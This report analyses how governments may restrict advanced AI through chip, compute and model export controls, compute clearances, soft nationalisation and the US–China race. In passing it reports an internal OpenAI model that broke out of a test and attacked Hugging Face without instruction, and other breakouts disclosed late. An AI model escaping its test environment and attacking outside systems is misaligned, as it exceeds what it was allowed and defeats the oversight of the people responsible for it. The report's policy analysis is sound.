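# How governments are likely to respond to advanced AI: limits on access to models and computing power, and the US–China framing

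## What a state can restrict: chips, computing power, models and people

Access controls in artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that let only some people, firms or countries use an AI model or the hardware behind it. The United States has applied them to hardware since October 2022, when it banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. In June 2026 it applied them to models, ordering the developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had lifted those restrictions by 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A US rule of November 2026 extended the controls to computing power that data centres abroad rent out. How far any government can take such measures depends on how developers build these models and how users access them.

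### How a model gets from chips to users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer first designs an artificial neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has those files can run the model without its developer.

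Training an AI model takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance for the price doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. After the main training run, developers refine the model further in a stage called post-training. In 2024 this typically took much less compute than the main run, but the international *AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's article of the same name.

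Using a finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of people takes many copies. Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute already went to inference rather than training.

A developer can let people use the model in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access over the internet, either through a chat page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer then knows who holds an account, can refuse a request and can withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model, but it then can't shut off the copies people have downloaded.

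Laws that control what crosses a border are hard to apply to hosted access, because it isn't obvious that anything has left the country when someone abroad uses a model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that the weights of the leading American models stay in the United States while people all over the world use the models, sometimes through other firms' products built on them.

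### Six points of control

Most of the law so far concerns the sale of chips, and its main instrument is the export control, a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Exporters can apply for a licence, so the requirement is not quite a ban. BIS decides applications under a review policy that it can rewrite, as it did for certain semiconductors in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a seller of AI chips needs a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country on a US list that includes China, even if the buyer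 operates elsewhere.

A customer who can't buy the chips may still be able to rent access to them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) noted that US law restricted the export of the chips but did not stop the same customers from using them remotely. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long held that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

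Egan and Heim's remedy was the know-your-customer check, which requires a supplier to establish who its customer is and who owns it. Banks have done this for years, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) compared it to airlines' duty to verify their passenger lists. The November 2026 rule includes a version of this check. Hardware suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have ties to the listed countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

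Anyone who has a model's weights, whether a thief or a licensed recipient, can run it without the developer's servers, so controlling the weights is a separate matter from controlling access to those servers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies about helping to train such models for customers headquartered outside a group of favoured countries, because the weights would probably be sent abroad. BIS never enforced the rule. Its November 2026 replacement removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so US export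 law no longer has an entry specifically for them.

With a hosted model, the state can order the developer to turn certain users away. Such orders were new in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 based on the view that remote use of software is not an export, and that companies across the industry relied on them. The state cannot restrict access to a model's weights once they are published, so it has to act before release. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences only for closed weights, so it did not restrict publication.

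A state can also restrict which people have access to a technology. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. If a French engineer reads controlled designs in California, for example, the law counts it as an export to France. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic expressly covered deemed exports, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so it applied to the company's own foreign employees.

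For an ordinary security clearance, by contrast, a government agency looks into a person's past, finances and foreign ties, and decides whether that person may see classified information. The agency grants the clearance to an individual, normally for a job that requires it, and can withdraw it.

| Control point | Who comes under scrutiny | Who does the checking | What a refused party can still do |
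|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips | The buyer and its parent company | The seller, then the licensing agency | Rent compute, buy chips of another country's design, or find a middleman |
| Rental of compute | The customer and its owners | The data centre and its hardware supplier, under state rules | Rent less than the legal threshold, hide behind a front company, or build a data centre with other chips |
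| Custody of weights | The recipient of the files; the developer guarding them | The licensing agency for transfers, where a rule exists; the developer for security | Steal the files, train a rival model, or use the hosted version |
| Use of a hosted model | The user | The developer, on the state's orders | Use another model, go through a reseller, or run an open-weight model |
| Publication of weights | The developer | The state, if it has a rule that applies before release | Sell hosted access instead |
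| Employment of staff | The employee | The employer for deemed exports; a state agency for security clearances | Take the same skills to a developer elsewhere |

The last column matters most because the control points are substitutes for one another. A company that can't buy chips can rent them. If it can't rent enough to train a model, it can use someone else's, and if the host refuses access, it may be able to download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Restricting one option therefore mostly shifts demand to the next. The US sequence fits this pattern, since it targeted chip sales in 2022 and remote access to the same chips four years later. Substitutes also exist within a single row. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reported that BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US rules, which suggests there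 was some demand for them.

### Why compute looks easier to control

People who design controls have focused more on compute than on any other input to a model. The standard argument for this focus, made by Sastry and colleagues in 2024, rests on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable. The large AI installations of 2024 held tens of thousands of chips, drew as much power as tens of thousands of American households and could cost several billion dollars to build, which is hard to do quietly. (Detecting a building is not the same as knowing what happens inside. An owner could conceal one underground, and satellite images don't show whether the machines are training a frontier model or running payroll, so a regulator needs reports from the operator.)

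Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. While one customer is using a chip, another cannot, and whoever has the chip can unplug it as a last resort. Data and algorithms can't be controlled in this way. Once a method is public, anyone can easily copy it. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

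Third, regulators can count computing power. Chips come in whole numbers and have known speeds, so a law can set a numerical threshold, while no comparable unit exists for a research team's talent. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which TechCrunch equated with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

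The fourth property is that the supply chain is narrow. According to the United Nations brief, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. A government that can influence a few firms can therefore influence nearly everyone downstream.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties, and rated neither data nor algorithms "high" on any. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking seems right. They rated trained models low for detectability and quantifiability but high for concentration, because few organisations can produce a frontier model. That concentration is why one letter to one company in June 2026 could take two models away from every customer in the world.

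The argument for controlling compute weakens as algorithms and hardware improve, because any given capability needs less compute each year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who favour compute controls, acknowledge this in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), but reply that it matters whether one cares about relative or absolute capability. Controls can still affect who has the best model for as long as more compute produces a better one. They are less suited to restricting a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, because the compute it requires shrinks until regulators can no longer detect it. Some abilities have never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. A threshold low enough to catch the next such system would also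 catch a great deal of harmless research.

### What a compute clearance would add

None of the checks above determines whether a domestic company with clean ownership papers should be running a very large training job. An export licence depends on the goods, the recipient and the intended use. A know-your-customer check establishes identity and ownership, so a customer with bad intentions can pass it. A security clearance does assess trustworthiness, but only for access to secrets.

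Compute clearance is a label for a family of proposals to vet people or organisations before they use large amounts of compute, at home as well as abroad. Sastry and colleagues discussed the core idea in 2024 as a licence to access large amounts of compute or to use them for specific purposes. Advocates want scrutiny to come before a dangerous model exists. Critics answered that licences would keep out new competitors, centralise power and invite regulatory capture, in which regulated firms come to steer their regulator. The 2024 paper's authorship matters a little here, because several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which might well gain from a barrier to entry. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues disclosed this themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* and called suspicion about it healthy.

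Much of the design is undecided, including whether the clearance would apply to a firm, a project or a person, what would count as proof of trustworthiness, and how often the holder would have to renew it. No state is known to have issued a permit under this name. The November 2026 rule is related, but it depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, and it requires those who supply or operate the hardware to obtain the licence.

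States could intervene at many points and have tried only some of them. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd (2025) expected that once governments saw advanced AI as a source of power or danger, they would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and try to keep others from getting it. He left open whether they would act in time, and thought it much harder to stop software from spreading abroad than to control laboratories at home.

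Restrictions on chips and computing power also involve states other than the United States and China. Herd singled out those two because they lead in AI and in political and military power, but TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and the data centres that the November rule is meant to reach are in third countries.

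## The view that states will take control once they see what is at stake

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Seth Herd says he thinks governments could gain control of AGI without nationalising anything. He dismisses outright nationalisation as too clumsy and turns to lesser measures, which he feels people have overlooked while arguing about takeovers. Herd disclaims any expertise in law or government, and he wrote in a rush in March 2025, the day before a deadline for public comment on US AI policy. He is still a good place to start because he sets out each step plainly enough for a reader to check.

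### From motive to method

States exist in large part to guard their security, so they want to have any technology that shifts the balance of power and keep it from rivals. Herd expected AGI to be such a technology because it could invent new technologies, including weapons, faster than people can. If it could also improve itself, the first state to have it might stay ahead permanently.

Officials have to see what is at stake before they can act, and Herd conceded that AGI was still highly theoretical in early 2025. He expected evidence to build up before AGI arrived, if progress stayed fairly steady. He also expected national security staff to take it seriously sooner than elected politicians, because their job is to watch the international balance of power. A sudden leap in capability would make it harder for officials to notice in time, and Herd accepted that a company might escape its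 own government's control if the leap were fast enough.

Herd thought the United States already had the legal powers it needed. He listed export controls, the classification of secrets and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He said he got the list from two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, so it is a lead to follow up rather than a legal opinion.

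Part of this view has since found support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Under the paper's tentative reading of the statute, the government could use those powers to take up the necessary compute, which might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project without nationalising any company. Export controls have already been tested in practice. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was enough to take two models off the market, despite BIS's older advice on remote use. Agencies seem able to apply existing law broadly when they are willing to reinterpret it and the company complies.

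Herd put less weight on statutes than his list suggests. He expected governments to write new laws quickly in a crisis, and thought existing laws mattered mainly because they make a polite request hard to refuse. His scenario begins with a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory and asking to follow its progress. They explain that nothing is official and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress and the president out of it. These visits take little effort, and nobody in government has to decide anything yet. If AGI later looks imminent, the same officials already know whom to call and what to ask for. A company could hide its work or go to court, but Herd thought neither would succeed.

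Events in 2026 largely fit this view, at least as Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, described them that August in *Locked Down*. He reported that American developers were asking permission before releasing models, though no law required it. Officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, its restricted programme, and OpenAI held back its 5.6 series of models at the government's request. Leicht thought the companies complied partly because they feared what the administration might do otherwise and partly because they had become alarmed by their own products.

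### Nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography

Herd also appeals to history, citing three technologies that states tried to control once their importance was obvious. By his account, governments dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed the spread of missiles, and failed to control cryptography. He covers all three in a single sentence and doesn't explain why the results differed.

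A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large industrial plants can make, so governments can track the material. They coordinate exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, measure shipments before and after transit, and tell their allies about suspicious buyers. Control was also easier because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few other nuclear powers, and because governments had built the bomb themselves and had no private industry to take over. AI chips are similar to nuclear material in that they come from a very narrow supply chain. But once a model is trained, its weights are files that can be copied, unlike uranium, and an inspector who counts chips won't notice the copying.

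Missiles are a more complicated case because a rocket that launches satellites shares much of its technology with one that carries a warhead. A general ban would have hurt civilian space programmes, so in 1987 a group of supplier states settled for common export guidelines, the Missile Technology Control Regime. North Korea and Iran built ballistic missiles anyway, though the controls probably made the work slower and more expensive.

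Encryption is mathematics that runs on an ordinary computer. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition for export purposes into the 1990s, while programmers published their code and online commerce came to depend on encryption. Officials eventually gave up most of the controls. Leicht argues that this failure is a poor guide to AI because encryption was too hard for any state to control, whereas AI developers depend on enormous data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. He is right about the companies that build frontier models, but an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded is as hard to control as encryption was.

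The best comparison depends on the stage. Making a frontier model is somewhat like enriching uranium, but a published model is much more like an encryption program. Missiles are probably the closest match of the three for whether a few leading states can keep advanced AI from other governments. With missiles, too, a large civilian use ruled out a simple ban, and suppliers could delay a determined state but not stop it.

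Herd picked technologies that states had tried to control, so his cases can't show how often states try. The US military paid for the network that grew into the internet, and the government then let it spread. Herd would presumably answer that AGI matters far more to the balance of power than the early internet appeared to. That may be true, but then his argument rests on the stakes, and the precedents add little. The precedents do show that governments can try to control a technology and fail, since they tried in all three cases and more or less succeeded in one.

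### Control without ownership

Governments have many options between an unofficial visit and a takeover. Herd drew on a 2024 model of US behaviour called soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over private AI developers without state ownership. According to this model, the government will choose from a range of measures as its security worries grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort.

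The reasons for expecting governments to stop short of taking control are mostly practical. The AI industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and nothing like it existed when the atomic bomb was built. Several frontier developers are part of companies worth over a trillion dollars each, and their AI work is built into everything else those companies sell. American policymakers also tend to believe that competition produced the US lead, and they would be reluctant to end that competition.

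The menu runs from mild to severe in each area of a developer's business, and most of the items have an American precedent.

| Area | Milder measure | Severer measure | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspections and early access to new models | Permanent government staff inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Board seats with votes; a say over executives | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
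| Development | Reports on large training runs | A licence for each run, or a ban | Government approval of new drugs |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | The Department of Energy's management of uranium |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on foreign travel; state employment | Travel restrictions in the Manhattan Project |
| Finance | A minority stake, or a "golden share" with a veto | A majority stake or complete purchase | General Motors, 2009; the railway company Conrail, 1976 |

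The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad. Early readers objected that ordinary contracts and routine oversight, common to most industries, hardly count as nationalisation, and the model's proponents agreed. If every form of regulation counts, a forecast of soft nationalisation is almost certain to come true. The forecast can be tested only through its more specific predictions, which are that controls will increase as fears about security grow, that they will stop short of state ownership, and that the United States won't slow frontier development unless rivals such as China agree to do the same. The June 2026 order doesn't contradict the last prediction, because it restricted the use of finished models and not their development.

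### The monopoly on violence

In Herd's account, states worry mostly about one another, while in Leicht's they worry about private actors. Early nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who could challenge them, and states have since kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. Leicht argues that frontier AI threatens this monopoly because it puts destructive ability in private hands. His main example is an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instruction. He expects the danger to extend from cyberattacks to biology. He also expects today's frontier abilities to appear eventually in open-weight models that run on consumer hardware, and he thinks no government will tolerate that.

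Much of his case concerns how officials and companies talk past each other. An official asks whether someone could steal a model, remove its safeguards or trick it into ignoring them. The company honestly answers that there probably won't be many successful attacks and that copying the model would take time. Those probabilities may satisfy an engineer, but not an intelligence officer or a frightened politician. The answers are even worse for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out.

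Leicht divides what follows into three stages. In the early stage, which he thought the United States had reached by August 2026, officials make requests and developers comply. In the middle stage, those requests become standard procedure. The government sees each model before anyone else does, and an agency that dislikes what it finds can hold the model back by prolonging its tests, without announcing a ban. He says little about the late stage, but suggests reading the export rules and the Defense Production Act to work out how quickly a president could turn a private AI company into an arm of the state. He also thinks a lockdown could last, because a government that holds the best AI can use it to monitor chips and catch competitors.

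His claim of inevitability is stronger than his evidence. He concedes that officials often half-reverse their interventions, but argues that some part usually remains. Sometimes none does. He predicted that multinationals would need permission to export model weights, but the United States had already issued such a requirement in January 2025, and BIS never enforced it and later dropped it.

Leicht doesn't welcome the future he predicts. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role alongside the intelligence services, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become so good at testing models that the state has less reason to do all of it in secret.

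### Keeping AI from terrorists

Leicht describes what governments will do when they become frightened, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest programme for what they should do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. One part of their strategy is nonproliferation, borrowed from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It targets what they call rogue actors, mainly terrorist groups and small pariah states.

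Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks. This is normally accurate enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut down if it had been moved to an unauthorised one. It could also need a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep running, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues say that these features would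 reduce smuggling but not end it.

The emphasis on chips is based on a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. This shows that more compute makes better models, but not that a group with little compute is harmless, since it could run a model that someone else had paid to train.

The second line of defence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose protects the weights and the research behind them. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and disaffected employees, but consider security against a superpower implausible. They write that a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send that talent abroad and weaken the United States. They worry more about the weights being published, because terrorists could then get them too, and they propose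 an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

The third line is safeguards in the AI systems people use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, and filters would check inputs and outputs. A virologist with a legitimate need could prove her identity and get fuller access. Governments would have to test the safeguards themselves, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the state to license developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

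This programme is narrower than what Herd forecast. It aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists while accepting that rival great powers will have it, and it gives China reasons to join in. Its proponents present it as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Proposals for a state-run project

Some people expect, or want, the US government to build superintelligence itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known forecaster of this outcome. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the government would end up in charge and that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

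That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project the first of its 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The recommendation also did not match the politics of the time. Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), noted that many in both parties wanted to outcompete China, but that neither Congress nor the Trump administration then intended to regulate AI much.

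*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project might work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed over a hundred specialists. They base their case on security. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States, and that an American breakthrough might therefore reach the Chinese government before it reached the US government. Outsiders can't easily judge this because most of the sources are anonymous and the brothers have blacked out parts of the text, although they also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets.

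The Harrises concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, since it already handles supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that the state could run frontier AI development day to day. Money is also an obstacle, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of all the federal spending that Congress sets each year. The Harrises therefore settled on a partnership in which companies and their investors would build the models and the government would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. In practice, this is close to the severe end of soft nationalisation.

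Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a national superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a reason not to start one, because China could spot the site by satellite and would sabotage it rather than accept permanent American dominance. Harris and Harris reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same attack. The two sides disagree about whether a rival reacts to the technology being built or to who is building it. A declared national bid for dominance seems more provocative than a commercial product, even if the technology is identical.

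In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think the US government may well launch a national AI project, but they consider it too dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. They rate the project's risk of misuse by outsiders as low, but its risks of war, loss of control over the AI and a lasting bad regime as high. They don't expect a hands-off approach to last, because they think governments will step in as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

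### Fewer actors, more power in each

Herd weighs similar considerations and reaches no verdict. In favour of state control, he says, fewer organisations would hold AGI, so there would be fewer chances for one to release it recklessly or use it for harm, and governments are usually more patient than companies. But he warns that dangerous people might gain control and nobody could later remove them. A race between companies would also become a race between states with a history of distrust and war, any of which might rush out a system it couldn't control. He calls state control possibly the best of a bad set of options, and thinks that if it is coming anyway, it should come while governments can still limit the spread of AGI.

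Two of these entries conflict. Governments may be patient in general, but not when they believe a rival is about to overtake them, and Herd expects that belief to drive them. The main benefit is also less certain than the main drawback. Taking charge of the laboratories at home concentrates power immediately, but the number of actors falls only if other countries can't train or copy similar models, and Herd thought that stopping software at the border was much harder than taking over the laboratories. A state that took over its laboratories but failed to stop the software from spreading would have concentrated power and worsened the race, and other countries would still have the technology.

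## The view that states will act lightly, inconsistently or too late

Herd and Leicht both start from what a state could gain by controlling advanced AI, while people who expect weaker action start from the drawbacks of control. A rule on frontier developers slows a country's own companies as soon as it takes effect, but the disaster it is meant to prevent may come years later or never. An official who understands the danger can therefore still find a reason to wait.

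### Rivalry and the cost of going first

Suppose two rival states would both be safer if both restrained their AI developers. Each fears that if it acts alone, the other will pull ahead. If neither can verify what the other is doing, each has a reason to delay its rules, and both end up with the risk they wanted to avoid. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects evidence that American and Chinese leaders reason roughly like this. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

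Much of his American evidence is rhetoric, such as Senator Ted Cruz's statement in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But some of it is action. Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after taking office that year, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Companies made the same argument as Cruz. In a submission to the government, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies.

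China's draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence in advance. The final version of July 2023 dropped that blanket requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". The evidence on China is weaker than the evidence on the US because the Chinese government deliberates in private, so Abiri has to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts.

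He wrote the article to attack this reasoning. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that abandons its safeguards gains a lead of a few months. That may well be a bad trade, but the forecast of light regulation could still be right, because officials act on what they believe. He thinks this reasoning survives because companies like freedom and politicians like simple stories.

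Fear of a rival discourages rules that bind a country's own developers, but it encourages rules that keep foreigners away from chips and models. The rivalry argument therefore predicts light regulation only for domestic developers, so the US export controls are not evidence against it.

### Governments need the companies they would control

Regulators have to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and the developers often know best how to do that. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, pointed out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction are unsettled. Under the framework, a federal testing centre would develop the methods later, together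 with the firms whose models it would test.

The dependence grows if the government also buys its AI from those firms. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), a study of how slowly the US government has adopted AI, argues that suppliers could use their position to evade oversight and steer policy, and that the government is likely to lose bargaining power as frontier development concentrates in fewer companies.

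Companies have helped write the rules. In August 2026 the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clarify how it would deal with frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing the models, and that the government chose not to publish it. Smaller AI companies, which hadn't shaped the rules and couldn't read them, were unhappy. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whom the agreement favors.

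But companies need the government too. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) mocks technology executives for humouring the president to protect their federal contracts, and Leicht thought developers obeyed informal requests partly out of fear. The government's dependence on the firms better explains why officials write rules jointly with them than why officials would write none.

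### Too few people who understand the technology

Forethought's study deals mainly with how the government uses AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would do most of the regulating. The government lags because it pays too little to compete for technical talent, its procurement is convoluted, and civil servants who try something new take a risk for little reward. Forethought expected the gap between government and companies to widen, because a company that uses AI well gains money and experience that help it use the next system. It acknowledged that AI progress might stall, or that the government might make adoption a top priority or begin to control development directly.

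The federal centre that tests frontier models shows how little expertise the government has. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

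An agency with an old computer system could still employ good model testers, because using AI and regulating it are different tasks. Some measures need little technical expertise, such as BIS's June letter to Anthropic, which required lawyers more than engineers. Testing a model before release or judging whether a safeguard works takes far more. A government short of technical staff can do very little or do something crude, but it will struggle with anything in between, which would make its policy look inconsistent even if its aims never changed.

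### Who benefits from the boom

Politicians can point to new investment more easily than to a disaster they prevented. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that the president had made clear he put outpacing China and preserving AI's economic gains above growing public concern, which he had called a "hoax".

By late 2026, though, those gains were probably winning little support outside the administration. Communities across the country opposed new data centres because of their electricity use and the effect on utility bills, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CNN said that the frustration was disrupting races for the November midterm elections. Democrats won new majorities in those elections, and Engadget expected them to investigate the technology companies. Anger about electricity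 bills may lead to rules on data centres but not on models, but it weakens the idea that growth will keep voters supporting the industry.

### The light-touch scenario

Barnett and Scher describe a light-touch scenario that these pressures could lead to, in which the US government keeps regulating AI companies about as loosely as it did in 2025 and private developers keep racing to build stronger systems. There is no national project and no agreed way to halt development if it becomes too dangerous. They consider this path dangerous because a developer could lose control of its system, or someone could use one to do great harm, before the government has prepared a response.

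Barnett and Scher don't expect this approach to last, so the scenario supports a forecast of light regulation only for a time. If governments regulate lightly until the systems have become decisive, they will also have acted too late.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the US government had many reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face over the summer. AI companies then disclosed a series of other breakouts, often weeks or months later and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

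On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in the newspaper Shorouk News, lists Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta among the signatories. NDTV Profit's September 2026 report on the signing also names xAI.

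The Accord takes up a single page. In it, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out, the companies undertake to do four things:

- monitor their models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- keep an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
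- hire an independent outside auditor to assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The Accord's commitments have no legal force, and the text says only that turning them into law may make sense "over time." Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters the companies understood they had to police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the audited firms will help decide what the auditors check. Crowell & Moring notes that such meetings may raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

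The Accord is good evidence for the light-touch view because it repeats an older policy. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, a president with a very different attitude to regulation chose the same approach, even though the models had become far more powerful and had begun breaking into other people's computers.

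### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it.

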